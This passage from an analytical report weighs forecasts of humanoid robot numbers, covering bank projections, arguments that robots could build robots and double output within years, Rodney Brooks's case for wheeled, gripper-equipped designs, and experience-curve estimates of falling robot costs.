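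The mix of robots and buyers matters as much as the total number shipped. Morgan Stanley expects full-size humanoids to rise to about 70 per cent of China's shipments in 2028, which would suggest that makers are selling robots for more than research and stage performances. Only 18 per cent of robots went to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026. If most go there by 2030 and the buyers reorder without subsidies, the high forecasts for workplaces will look much more credible. The best early sign that Bank of America's 2060 forecast is on track would be households continuing to pay for a robot after the first year.

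Robots sold in 2026 will show by 2030 whether a working life of five years or more is realistic. If robots last only three years, the fleet Morgan Stanley projects would need about 337 million replacements a year instead of 126 million.

Falling short of the high forecasts for 2030 would not rule out a billion robots by 2050. Yearly output would have to grow by an average of 26 per cent a year to rise from 1.2 million robots in 2030 to 126 million in 2050, or by 32 per cent a year if it started from 500,000.

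## The view that robots will build robots and multiply within years

The banks treat robots as products that some people make and other people buy. Some researchers expect robots to join the workforce that makes them, so that each generation builds a larger one. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, develop this idea for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. The researcher Carl Shulman had made a similar case on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023. The argument has four steps:

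1. AI becomes good enough to do the thinking in physical work, and directs people who supply the hands.
2. Robots become good enough to replace the hands.
3. Robots and automated factories make more robots and more factories, so their number grows exponentially.
4. Better technology makes each robot and factory cheaper to build, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

Davidson and Hadshar call their paper a rough research note and have limited confidence in its numbers.

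### Human hands first

Shulman points out that even factory workers spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to do. He supposes that physical movement makes up about 10 per cent of work. If AI did the rest, workers could spend far more of the day moving things, and office workers who had lost their jobs could join them. An untrained person with a phone and a headset could follow an AI's instructions for every stage of the job. Shulman would have many of these people build robots, partly in converted car plants. He estimates that the car industry makes enough machinery, by weight, for a billion human-sized robots a year. Weight is a poor guide, though, because cars contain few of the precision reducers and screws that robots need.

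Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI could raise physical output about tenfold by directing people's work. They expect a doubling from better workers, a tripling from better-run firms and another doubling from office workers who switch to manual jobs. The forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* suggests this could happen within a few years.

A tenfold increase looks too high. The best firms tend to have better workers and newer machines as well as better managers, so multiplying the gains probably counts some of them twice. In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, finds that a plant that outperforms 90 per cent of its industry gets only roughly 50 per cent more output than the average plant from the same inputs, and that AI could close about a third of that gap. But robot production could still multiply without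 a tenfold rise in total output, because the industry is so small that it could grow for years by drawing workers and machines from other industries.

### The first doubling

For the third step, Davidson and Hadshar imagine a network of factories whose machines make parts, the machines that make those parts, and new factories. No single robot has to build a copy of itself. They use two methods to estimate how long this network would take to double.

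One method compares the value of factories with what they produce:

*doubling time = value of buildings and equipment ÷ value added per year*

Value added is what a factory's output sells for, minus the cost of the materials and parts it bought. US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, which gives a doubling time of about two years. Davidson and Hadshar print these amounts as billions, which must be a slip but doesn't change the ratio. Official data used in Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* put all private plant and equipment in the United States at about $27 trillion. $5.4 billion would be one five-thousandth of that, and manufacturers must own more.

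Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year estimate. They consider it a small problem that complex factories often take more than a year to build, because determined builders have finished very ambitious ones faster. The calculation also ignores the cost of labour, but they expect the gain from round-the-clock operation to outweigh it. They think AI management could cut the time by a factor of two to four. They conclude that the first doubling would take about a year or less.

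The other method estimates how soon a robot could earn back its purchase price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot running around the clock would work three times as many hours, and Davidson and Hadshar assume that with expert AI direction it would get twice as much done per hour. Its work would then be worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months.

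A doubling time of five months is too short because it leaves out most of the cost of new factories. The price of a robot today includes a small share of the cost of a factory that may last ten years. To double in one year, the whole system must build a second factory within that year, so the factory cost per robot rises tenfold. The doubling time is then about 1.1 years if factory costs make up a fifth of a robot's price today, and about two years if they make up all of it. Davidson and Hadshar also get one to two years, but halve it because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price.

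Shulman reasons similarly. He starts with a $50,000 robot that produces a few hundred thousand dollars of value a year, and accepts that doubling everything in a year could raise capital costs tenfold. He expects mass production, better designs and the removal of wages to offset that increase. He puts the doubling time at less than a year at first and months later.

The payback time depends heavily on how much work the robot can do. A robot that works 12 hours a day at half the speed of an ordinary worker would do $30,000 worth of work a year. It would take more than three years to earn back $100,000, even before any adjustment for factories.

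Davidson and Hadshar also give two different estimates of the first doubling time, around a year in the main text and "a few years" at the end of the appendix. If the number of robots doubled every year, it would grow from 100,000 to 300 million in less than twelve years. With a doubling every three years, the same growth would take about 35 years, unless the doublings sped up.

Both rates are slower than the recent growth of humanoid output, which has doubled about every six months. The industry can grow that fast because it is small and buys its motors, steel and electricity from a much larger economy. Robots that build robots would matter most later, once the industry was too large to keep growing this way.

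### Why doublings could get shorter

If robots and everything needed to make them became half as expensive, the same amount of work would produce twice as many robots, and the growth rate would double. Davidson and Hadshar have no reliable figures for robots, so they look at how costs have fallen in other industries. They conclude that the number of robots would have to double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. The figure for the economy as a whole is three doublings, which corresponds to a learning rate of about 21 per cent.

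Suppose the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, the next three take three months each, and so on. The total time approaches six years as the number of doublings grows. Since nothing can double infinitely often in six years, some physical limit must stop the process.

Davidson and Hadshar look for that limit in biology. Some bacteria double within hours, but they are too simple to be a good model for machines that have to build a whole economy. Fruit flies have brains and can double their numbers in days under good conditions. Since even fruit flies may be too weak and simple, Davidson and Hadshar settle on days or weeks as the fastest plausible doubling time. Shulman also cites cyanobacteria, microbes that live on sunlight. The fastest of them can double in a day.

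They check this limit with a calculation based on energy:

1. About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the Earth. Five per cent of that is 10¹⁶ watts.
2. If a robot used 100 watts, like a human body, this would be enough for 10¹⁴ robots, or 100 trillion.
3. Makers had built fewer than 100,000 humanoids when the paper came out, so the number could grow by a factor of a billion, or nine factors of ten.
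4. If it takes five factors of ten in production to make doublings ten times faster, the doubling time falls from a year to a few days. If it takes three, the time falls to a few hours.

These doubling times describe what Davidson and Hadshar call the nanotechnology stage, in which machines build things on a very small scale, and have little bearing on factories that make humanoids. By the same reasoning, a population of one billion robots would already double every 17 days. Builders usually test the strength of ordinary concrete after 28 days, so a robot factory could hardly double in 17 with anything like today's methods.

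A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* made a similar objection about energy. Solar panels need time to generate as much energy as it took to make them, about a year for current panels, so an economy that runs on solar power can't double faster than that. Another reader replied that this time is not set by the laws of physics, since duckweed can double within days. Duckweed shows only that fast growth is possible in principle, and nobody knows how to build a solar panel or a gearbox that way.

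Binder shows why delays matter more as growth speeds up. If new equipment takes *L* years to come into use, then

*g = a × e^(−g × L)*

where *g* is the growth rate, *a* is the rate without any delay and *e* is about 2.718. Suppose an industry could double every six months without delays, but new factories take six months to start working. It would actually double in about nine months. If its costs then halved, it would double in about six months rather than three. Cheaper robots help, but the building time makes up more and more of each doubling.

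Binder still thinks doubling times of four to eight months are possible with methods that exist now or that American industry used in the past. When an economy doubles every year, building a machine to last 30 years wastes materials, so builders would choose cheaper ones that wear out sooner. They could also return to older methods. A steel mill of the 1940s needed more workers but less machinery per tonne, which is an advantage if robots make labour almost free. Some delays would remain, such as the time it takes to harden concrete, cure furnace linings and fix faults in new chip factories.

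### What a manufacturing average leaves out

Dividing capital by value added assumes that all manufacturing could make factories. Much of that value comes from food, medicines, fuel and other goods that can't be made into factories. Manufacturers also buy electricity and ore from power companies and mines, whose equipment isn't included in the $5.4 trillion. For both reasons, two years could be too short as a starting point.

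Binder's method avoids most of this problem. It uses input-output tables, official statistics that record what each industry buys from every other industry. Binder adds the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, then calculates how fast the whole system could grow if robots did all the work and every industry reinvested its output. Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates a doubling time of between nine months and 1.2 years, after allowing for construction delays, costlier mining and a switch away from fossil fuels. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that the economy would double every 20 months if people consumed half the output instead of reinvesting it.

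This is much better support for a one-year doubling than either of Forethought's calculations, but it applies to an economy that doesn't exist yet. Machinery would have to rise from 1.1 per cent of output, its share in the United States today, to about 17 per cent, and basic metals from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent. Until then, the shortage of machines that make machines would hold growth back.

Binder also models that transition, and finds that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. In Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the number of robots reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth year if factories run day and night. The banks expect a fleet of that size around 2040 or 2050. But the eight years start only when robots can do all the work, and Binder assumes that investment then goes wherever it speeds up growth most.

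Chip factories are among the hardest plants to build quickly. One reader argued that doubling advanced chip production every year could be the main obstacle, because extra money might not speed up such a complicated industry. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment needed and that the industry could make up for long building times by starting more factories at once, but admitted to not having studied the question in detail. The problem may affect robots less than it affects data centres, since many of a robot's chips don't have to be the most advanced kind.

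Wear also slows the doubling. Suppose 100 robots and their factories make 100 new robots a year. If a fifth of the original robots wear out in that year, 180 are left, and the number takes about 14 months to double. If half wear out, doubling takes about 20 months, and if all of them wear out, the number doesn't grow.

Binder's calculation includes normal wear on equipment. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as expected, the economy in the calculation doubles in 1.5 to 2.1 years instead of about one, not counting delays and depletion. A robot that lasted a tenth as long as expected would cost roughly ten times as much per hour of work, so short-lived robots would slow growth but not stop it, unless they needed more repair work than they could do themselves.

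### If a tenth of the work stays with people

The argument depends on robots being able to do nearly every job in the chain, including repairs. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluator METR, thinks it more likely than not that within ten years AI systems will be able to maintain and expand their own mines, power plants and factories without people. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics, puts the chance of this within 20 years at less than 10 per cent.

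Suppose a robot industry, including all its suppliers, employs 1 million people and makes 1 million robots a year. Robots then take over 90 per cent of the work. If all the people move to the remaining 10 per cent, they can support the production of 10 million robots a year. If output doubles every year, the industry reaches that level in a little over three years.

After that, the industry can't grow faster than its human workforce unless robots take over more of the work. If the workforce grows by 10 per cent a year, output doubles about every seven years. To keep doubling output every year with the same number of people, the industry would have to halve the human share of the work every year, from 10 per cent to 5, then to 2.5. Its growth rate would then depend on how quickly it could automate the last few tasks.

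Economists have studied the same problem for the whole economy. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, which would let machines copy themselves, would dramatically raise growth. But *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an article in World Commerce Review, credits Jones and Tonetti (2026) with the finding that growth from AI trails off if people remain essential for some tasks. The article adds that growth could still be explosive if AI took over new tasks fast enough.

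Binder thinks the tasks left to people would only delay growth in robot production. If people had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, and by then AI would probably have found a way to automate the rest. The industry could also hire more people. In the example above, making 37.5 million robots a year, enough to maintain a fleet of 300 million if each lasts eight years, would take 3.75 million people, or about one in a thousand of the world's workers. Needing some human workers could therefore rule out endless doubling but still allow a very large fleet.

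Lee objects that the remaining people can't simply move to where the industry needs them. If robots can do 99 per cent of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be at that mine to do the other 1 per cent. People also have to be on site to repair cables on poles and in crawl spaces. Lee thinks such jobs might require tens of millions of people. Much of the necessary knowledge is also unwritten. If every employee of the chip industry disappeared, Lee suspects it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks intact.

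Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this kind of knowledge because automating scarce experts is profitable, and that more capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. The argument is plausible for chip factories, where the rewards are enormous. It is less convincing for thousands of minor suppliers, each with its own unusual tasks, unless a general-purpose robot can learn them all, as Cotra expects.

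### What robots do in robot factories now

Robotic arms already help make other robots, as Denain and Rivière note. This has not led to rapid growth: output of robotic arms doubles only about every eight years, because people still do much of the remaining work and the market for arms is limited. Many of these arms are also programmed for one job and can't be switched to other tasks when shortages arise.

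Humanoids contribute far less, because most of their factory projects are still trials. Even Tesla plans to use the first robots from its Optimus line to collect training data rather than for production work. That data could help later robots build robots, but for now people and conventional machines make humanoids.

Even capable humanoids might not speed up production much at first. Denain and Rivière estimate that plants assembling 10 million humanoids a year would need only 40,000 to 120,000 workers. Car companies already employ far more people than that, so a shortage of assembly workers is unlikely to limit output. Robots would make more difference if they could build factories, run the machines that cut precision gears, and make more of those machines.

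Cotra would like someone to track how many people it takes to keep AI systems and everything they depend on running. She guesses that it takes tens of millions today. A similar count for humanoids would show whether robots were starting to multiply. It would include the hours of human work and of humanoid work that go into each finished robot, including parts, factory construction and repairs.

If the hours of human work per robot fell from 200 to 100 in a year while the hours of humanoid work rose from 5 to 60, and output doubled with the same number of people, humanoids would have supplied part of the growth. If human hours fell just as much but humanoid hours stayed at 5, the cause would be ordinary tooling or simpler designs. A maker could publish these figures for its own plant now, but its suppliers' hours matter more because the suppliers make the scarce parts.

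## The view that robots made in the hundreds of millions will not be humanoids

Robots could become as common as the forecasts suggest without looking like people. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicts that there will be plenty of humanoid robots within fifteen years, but that they will look like neither today's humanoids nor humans. He expects them to have wheels instead of feet, one, two or three arms, and often simple grippers instead of hands. Brooks thinks people will still call them humanoids, just as "flying car" has come to mean an electric helicopter that can't drive on roads.

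Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and later Rethink Robotics, which sold factories thousands of robots with humanoid upper bodies. He has a commercial interest in the argument, because his current company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled robots for warehouses.

### Learning to use hands without touch

Brooks mainly objects that robot makers are training hands on the wrong data. Figure plans to teach its robots from everyday videos of people, and Tesla had workers fold T-shirts while wearing helmets and backpacks with five cameras. Such videos show where the fingers go but not how hard they press. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including roughly 1,000 in each fingertip. In a demonstration by Roland Johansson of Umeå University, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly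 and took about four times as long.

Machine learning works well on speech, images and text, so robot makers hope it will also give robots manual dexterity. Brooks replies that in those fields engineers already knew how to record the signal and turn it into a form a computer could learn from. Nobody can yet record, store and replay touch in a comparable way. He also suspects that researchers are teaching robots the wrong thing. Most robots learn to go straight from what they sense to the next movement, while people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

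One reader of the essay objected that language models learned to write without any contact with the things words refer to, which many experts had thought impossible. Enough video might similarly teach robots to use their hands. The reader conceded that nobody has dexterity data on the scale of the internet, and Tesla also seems to want more than video, since it plans to have thousands of Optimus robots practise tasks. Robots may also need less touch than people do. Denain and Rivière note that the company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. This is evidence against Brooks's pessimism about learning, but it supports his view of the robot's shape, because a robot that can manage with grippers doesn't need fingers.

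Experts disagree about how long this will take. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke in March 2025 of a "few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American. Brooks thought it would take more than ten years to deploy humanoids profitably with even minimal dexterity. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) predicted that robot hands in practical use would remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. His timescale partly reflects a rule in his *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations. But he admits that language models surprised him, so the rule can fail.

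Others share Brooks's doubts. O'Brien (2025) reports in *‘The question is really just how long it will take’* that people at a humanoid conference in December 2025 often mentioned his essay. Cosima du Pasquier, whose start-up works on robot touch, said there that the field had "a very, very big hill to climb".

Some of Brooks's complaints are already out of date. In January he wrote that humanoid companies had shown no practical work and that their robots' batteries lasted minutes rather than hours. Unitree's H2 runs for about three hours, and a Xiaomi robot has reached a 98 per cent success rate on screw tasks in a car factory, according to TrendForce's *Humanoid Robot Market Bulletin* (2026). At that rate, a robot doing one such task per car would still fail about once an hour on a line that makes a car a minute. Tesla's continuing trouble with the Optimus hand fits Brooks's view better.

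### When a walking robot falls

A walking humanoid balances by using powerful motors to correct each wobble. If the correction fails, the legs can swing with great force and hit anyone nearby. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from a full-size walking robot.

Humanoids become much more dangerous as they get larger. Doubling every dimension of a robot makes it eight times as heavy, so Brooks estimates that its motors must supply at least eight times as much energy. A simple fall releases sixteen times as much energy, because the heavier body also drops twice as far. A robot of the H2's size and weight, about 70 kg, would release roughly 600 joules in a fall, while a half-size copy would release about 40. Makers can reduce the risk by building lighter robots, but these can't carry much or help an elderly person out of bed.

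Safety standards create another problem. Factory robots have a red button that cuts the power to their motors, but a balancing robot may collapse when someone presses it. Rethink solved a similar problem for its robots' arms with a circuit that made the unpowered motors act as brakes. Brooks says somebody still has to invent an equivalent for legs.

A reader who appeared to speak for Agility Robotics replied that factories already accept robots that work behind barriers. The reader conservatively estimated that a robot able to work safely outside them was 24 months away, which would mean about September 2027. Barriers may be enough for many factories, but a robot behind one doesn't have to share space with people, so there is less reason to give it a human shape.

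Robots have become better at walking since Brooks wrote his essay. At the Beijing robot half marathon in April 2026, some robots ran faster than people and 38 per cent of teams used fully autonomous navigation, according to IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026). Better balance makes falls rarer, but a faster robot does more damage when it falls.

### Why a human shape might still win

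Stairs, door handles, ladders and tools suit human bodies, and employers would rather not rebuild them. A wheeled robot may have to stop at a single step. Homes are especially difficult. Chan reports that a woman in Beijing who tried a cleaning service with a two-armed robot found the robot too big to move around easily in a small house, and a human cleaner had to accompany it. Legged robots have not solved this problem either. In July 2026, Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that no laboratory had yet shown a robot that could get around an ordinary American home with its steps and clutter.

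In workplaces, people can change the job to suit the robot. Companies that ship parcels have chosen plastic bags that suction cups can lift without tearing. Suction grippers have also become much better at picking objects from jumbled piles, and Brooks says they now do it far better than any robot hand with fingers.

Mass production could favour a single design. Figure's chief executive describes the choice as between millions of types of robot and one humanoid that can do millions of tasks. Suppose ten types of special-purpose robot would sell 100,000 units each, while one humanoid could replace them all and sell a million. If the cost per robot falls by 20 per cent each time total production doubles, making a million humanoids instead of 100,000 cuts the cost of each by slightly more than half. To compete, a special-purpose robot would have to cost less than half as much to make as the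 humanoid at equal volumes.

Many special-purpose robots could pass that test, since they leave out most of a humanoid's joints. They could also share motors, cameras and computers, and the combined volume would make those parts cheaper. The market for grippers suggests that variety can last, since the German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 kinds with two parallel fingers.

### Legs or wheels, fingers or grippers

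The H2 is a typical full-size walking robot. Galbot's S1, launched in January 2026, has two arms on a wheeled base and handles heavy loads in factories and warehouses. Galbot said in March that it had successfully tested its technology on production lines at the battery maker CATL, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026).

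The next table compares the parts that differ between such machines. The leg figures are for the H2. The wheeled base is simple, with two drive motors and a lift, and the hand is as complex as the one on Tesla's Optimus.

| Part | Actuators | Precision parts | Battery load | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two legs | 12 | Large reducers or roller screws | High; usually draws power even when standing | The robot falls |
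| Wheeled base | 3 | Few | Low when standing still | The robot stops at a step, or tips if it reaches too far |
| Five-fingered hand | About 50 | Many tiny gears, tendons and touch sensors | Small | Fingers wear out or break |
| Two-fingered gripper | 1 | One small gear or screw | Small | The gripper drops awkward objects |

The choice of hands affects the number of actuators much more than the choice between legs and wheels. The H2 has 31 joints without hands. Two elaborate hands would bring it to 131 actuators, while two grippers would bring it to 33. Putting its upper body on the wheeled base would cut those totals to 122 and 24. But leg actuators are large and have to carry the whole robot, so each one is harder to replace with a cheap part.

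Replacing legs with wheels would not by itself make a humanoid radically cheaper. Actuators make up 40 to 60 per cent of the cost of a humanoid's parts. If all 31 of the H2's joints cost the same, those in its legs would account for 15 to 23 per cent of the cost of its parts. The real share is probably higher because leg joints are the largest, but a wheeled base costs money too.

A robot's price depends on much more than its legs. A basic full-size humanoid from the Chinese start-up EngineAI costs about $26,600, and one from Matrix Robotics costs about $99,000. Four-legged robots, which typically have twelve leg joints, start at around $1,600, so legs can be cheap if they don't have to carry much.

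Wheeled robots have a clearer advantage in running time. To work a full shift on one charge, a walking robot like the H2 would need a much bigger battery, and the extra weight would make its legs work harder. A wheeled robot can carry a heavy battery near the floor, where the weight makes it steadier.

Simpler machines may also last longer. One of Rethink's Sawyer robots, which have a single arm and no legs, had run for 35,236 hours, or about four years nonstop, when an Oregon factory shut it down in late 2025. That is far longer than advanced robot hands now last, though one robot doesn't establish an average.

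### The robots that factories already make

Denain and Rivière's estimates for 2025 show how small the humanoid industry is compared with other kinds of robot.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time of output | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | Research and marketing |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | Inspection, security and surveillance |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | Electronics and car factories |
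| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | Varied, with a recent surge in military use |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months | Mostly vacuum cleaning |

Denain and Rivière calculate that if these trends continued to 2031, there would be about 24 million four-legged robots, 312 million drones and 593 million wheeled robots. These must be running totals rather than yearly output, because at the table's growth rates, manufacturers would build only about 108 million wheeled robots in 2031. Their figure of 75 million humanoids for that year is therefore probably a running total too.

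The large numbers for wheeled robots and drones show that factories can make cheap moving machines by the tens of millions. But they are weak evidence of how quickly anyone could make robots with capable arms, because a machine like a robot vacuum cleaner has only a few small motors and no precision joints.

Counting joints gives a fairer comparison than counting machines. The humanoids built in 2025 had around 480,000 joints, at about 30 each. The four-legged robots had nearly a million, at twelve each, and the robotic arms had about 3.4 million, at six each. By that measure, the established robotic arm industry was only about seven times the size of the humanoid industry, although it made 36 times as many machines.

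Sales of these machines also show that customers will buy robots that do one job well. Output of robotic lawn mowers is growing by more than 300 per cent a year. About 40 per cent of the four-legged robots shipped in the first half of 2026 were for industrial use, according to Yicai Global's *Industrial-Grade Robodogs Make Up 40% of Global Shipments in First Half* (2026). That is more than twice the share of humanoids that went to factories and warehouses.

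Humanoids also compete with older machines that now run on better AI. IDC estimates that Chinese factories bought 5.74 billion yuan worth of AI-guided robots in 2025, including 3.62 billion yuan worth of systems built around conventional industrial robots. Special-purpose vehicles still dominate in warehouses, as 张 reports in *IDC报告:2025年全球人形机器人出货量激增508%,智元领跑五大应用场景*, although other industries are starting to use humanoids.

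AgiBot's customers seem to choose different shapes for different jobs. Its small walking X2 is popular for entertainment, while groups of its wheeled G2 work on production lines for electronics and car parts, according to Counterpoint. This is some of the best evidence for Brooks's view so far, though AgiBot may have designed and promoted the two models for those markets.

### Which forecasts depend on the shape

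Many shipment forecasts already include wheeled robots, so a shift from legs to wheels would not make most of them wrong. In April, IDC expected 510,000 humanoid shipments in 2030, with wheeled models growing by about 120 per cent a year and full-size walking models by more than 95 per cent. It has since raised the total to more than 750,000, Koetsier reports. Omdia's count for AgiBot also includes wheeled robots, according to Werner, in *Omdia*.

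The banks' forecasts for 2050 depend more on how many jobs a robot can do than on whether it walks. Morgan Stanley's assumption of one robot per job still makes sense if a wheeled robot with grippers can take over a warehouse worker's whole job, but not if employers buy special-purpose machines instead. One parcel-sorting machine might do the work of three people, while a floor-cleaning robot might do a tenth of one person's job. Hundreds of millions of robots could therefore take over far fewer than hundreds of millions of jobs.

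Bank of America expects most robots to be in homes by 2060. Forecasts for household robots depend more on the robots' shape, because many homes have stairs. Wheeled robots could still serve flats and single floors, and a household might prefer several cheap machines to one expensive robot.

Wheeled robots could use most of what humanoid makers are building up, including arms, cameras, computers, batteries and assembly plants. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory could make about 0.09 robots a year per square foot, close to the figure for car factories, and they find a similar density for four-legged robots. The size of the building therefore depends little on whether the robots have legs. Companies that make knee screws or robot fingers would lose the most.

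Replacing legs with wheels could speed up production by saving scarce reducers, since only 19 of the H2's 31 joints are in its upper body. If joint actuators were the only limit on production, makers could build about 60 per cent more wheeled robots than walking ones.

### Sales data that would decide it

Shipment counts would be much more useful if, for each type of customer, they separated legged robots from wheeled ones and robots with hands from those with grippers. IDC's growth rates imply that the wheeled share of shipments will rise by about 80 per cent between 2025 and 2030, for example from 25 to 46 per cent. But that rise could reflect weaker demand for dancing robots. The wheeled share of the robots that factories and warehouses reorder after a year of use would be a better test.

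The clearest evidence would come from customers who have used both wheeled robots with grippers and walking robots with fingers for the same job. Brooks will have been right about workplaces if these customers mostly reorder the wheeled robots, and wrong if they pay extra for the walking ones and let them work next to people without barriers. AgiBot sells both kinds and could publish repeat orders for each.

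Those figures should also include robotic arms and warehouse vehicles. If customers who try a two-armed wheeled robot then spend most of their next budget on single-purpose machines, even forecasts that count wheeled humanoids will be too high. For homes, makers would need to report how many customers keep their subscriptions, broken down by type of robot and by whether the home has stairs.

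## How far costs fall as output grows

Forecasts of hundreds of millions of robots, humanoid or not, assume that robots will become much cheaper. Forecasters expect this because most manufactured products cost less to make as companies gain practice. Nobody knows how fast the cost of humanoids will fall, and small differences in the rate lead to very different costs.

### The experience curve

An experience curve plots the cost of a product against cumulative output, the total number ever made. Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage, called the learning rate, each time cumulative output doubles.

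Suppose a robot costs *C₀* when makers have built *N₀* of them, and the learning rate is *λ*. One doubling brings the cost down to *C₀ × (1 − λ)*, and *d* doublings bring it down to *C₀ × (1 − λ)^d*. Getting from *N₀* robots to *N* takes log₂(*N/N₀*) doublings, so

*C = C₀ × (N/N₀)^(log₂(1 − λ))*

With a learning rate of 20 per cent the exponent is about −0.32.

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd applies this rule to humanoids. Todd starts with a cost of $100,000 at about 10,000 robots a year and assumes a learning rate of 20 per cent. A thousandfold increase in output is about ten doublings, which would cut the cost to about $10,700 ($100,000 × 0.8¹⁰). The next table repeats the calculation for other learning rates. Its last column assumes that makers have already built 20,000 robots and uses Musk's $20,000 target for Optimus as the cost to reach.

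| Learning rate | Exponent | Cost after 5 doublings | Cost after 10 doublings | Robots built before the cost reaches $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | −0.15 | $59,000 | $34,900 | 790 million |
| 20 per cent | −0.32 | $32,800 | $10,700 | 3 million |
| 30 per cent | −0.51 | $16,800 | $2,800 | 460,000 |

If the cost of a robot falls by 20 per cent each time the total number built doubles, the industry could reach $20,000 a robot within a few years of fast growth, but if it falls by only 10 per cent, the industry would first have to build more robots than UBS or Citi expects to be in use in 2050.

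### Yearly or cumulative output

Todd counts doublings of yearly output, while Wright's law uses cumulative output. The two give the same answer as long as output grows at a steady rate. For example, if output doubles every year for ten years, yearly output rises from 10,000 to 10.24 million and cumulative output from 20,000 to 20.48 million, both a 1,024-fold increase.

The two methods give different costs when the growth rate changes. If output then stayed at 10.24 million a year, the cost would stay at $10,700 under Todd's version. Under Wright's law, two more years of production would double the cumulative total and cut the cost to $8,600, and another four years would cut it to $6,900.

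A sudden jump in output would raise the average cost. Todd suggests that car factories could switch to making robots within a few years. If makers went from 10,000 robots one year to 10.24 million the next, they would have built only 20,000 robots before the jump. The first robots after it would still cost $100,000 each, the last about $13,400 and the average one about $19,500, nearly twice Todd's figure.

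Steady growth also makes it hard to tell whether experience causes costs to fall. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) explains that when production grows steadily, Wright's law and a fixed yearly percentage fall in cost (a general form of Moore's law) give similar forecasts. Robot parts could be getting cheaper partly because the car and electronics industries keep improving batteries, magnets and chips. If so, a jump in demand that made companies build robots much faster would lower robot costs by less than Wright's law predicts.

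### Rates in other industries

Todd's 20 per cent is the figure usually given for solar panels. Todd gives a range of 5 to 40 per cent for other industries but names no source. Micah Ziegler and Jessika Trancik found in 2021 that the price per unit of energy stored of lithium-ion cells had fallen by about 20 per cent per doubling. William Abernathy and Kenneth Wayne found a rate of about 15 per cent for Ford's Model T between 1909 and 1923. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) also notes that the Model T followed Wright's law quite well for a time.

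The Model T may be the best guide of these because workers assembled it from thousands of metal parts, while solar panels and battery cells are simple products that factories make in enormous numbers. But Ford kept the Model T's basic design for almost two decades, whereas robot makers bring out new models every year and have to relearn part of the work each time.

Researchers have tested Wright's law on price and production data for 62 technologies. Most of the technologies came from the energy, chemical and information technology industries, according to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of forecasting methods. The sample is broad but includes few products that resemble a robot.

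### What humanoids cost today

The cheapest humanoid now sells for less than a sixtieth of what the most expensive ones bring in per robot. Except for the G1's, the starting prices below are from China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026), as is the average for Leju, a Shenzhen maker. The UBTECH figure is revenue divided by robots sold, both from KrASIA's *UBTech's full-size humanoid robot revenue jumps 1,445% in H1 2026* (2026).

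| Robot | Price in yuan | Approximate price in dollars | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noetix Bumi | 9,998 | 1,500 | Starting price |
| Unitree R1, two-armed version | 26,900 | 4,000 | Starting price |
| Booster K1 | 29,900 | 4,400 | Starting price |
| Unitree G1 | 85,000 | 12,500 | Starting price |
| Astribot T1 | 89,900 | 13,300 | Starting price |
| AgiBot, all models | 206,000 | 30,000 | Company revenue per robot, first half of 2026 |
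| Leju Kuavo | 308,100 | 45,000 | Average price in 2025 |
| UBTECH, full-size models | 641,000 | 95,000 | Revenue per robot with services, first half of 2026 |

Leju's average price fell by nearly 26 per cent in 2025, and UBTECH's revenue per full-size robot fell by about a quarter in a year. AgiBot's revenue per robot did not fall. Global Times gives its 2025 revenue as 1.05 billion yuan, which is also about 206,000 yuan for each robot it shipped. AgiBot tripled its cumulative output in the following six months. It may have sold more expensive models or more services, but its accounts so far show no sign of falling prices.

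Published estimates of parts costs are less reliable. Robots in Life's *The Future of Humanoid Robots*, a web page that compiles analysts' figures, says Goldman Sachs found that manufacturing costs fell 40 per cent between 2023 and 2024, when analysts had expected 15 to 20 per cent. Makers were building so few robots then that mass production can hardly explain the fall. Cheaper designs and better suppliers are more likely causes.

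The same page cites a Bank of America estimate that actuators make up 40 to 50 per cent of parts costs, near the lower end of Humanoid.guide's range. The share depends on how complex the hands are.

### Unitree's prices and Unitree's costs

Unitree's prospectus, published in May 2026 for its stock market listing, makes it possible to separate the price of its robots from their cost. The cost figures below are the total production cost of the robots sold, divided by the number sold.

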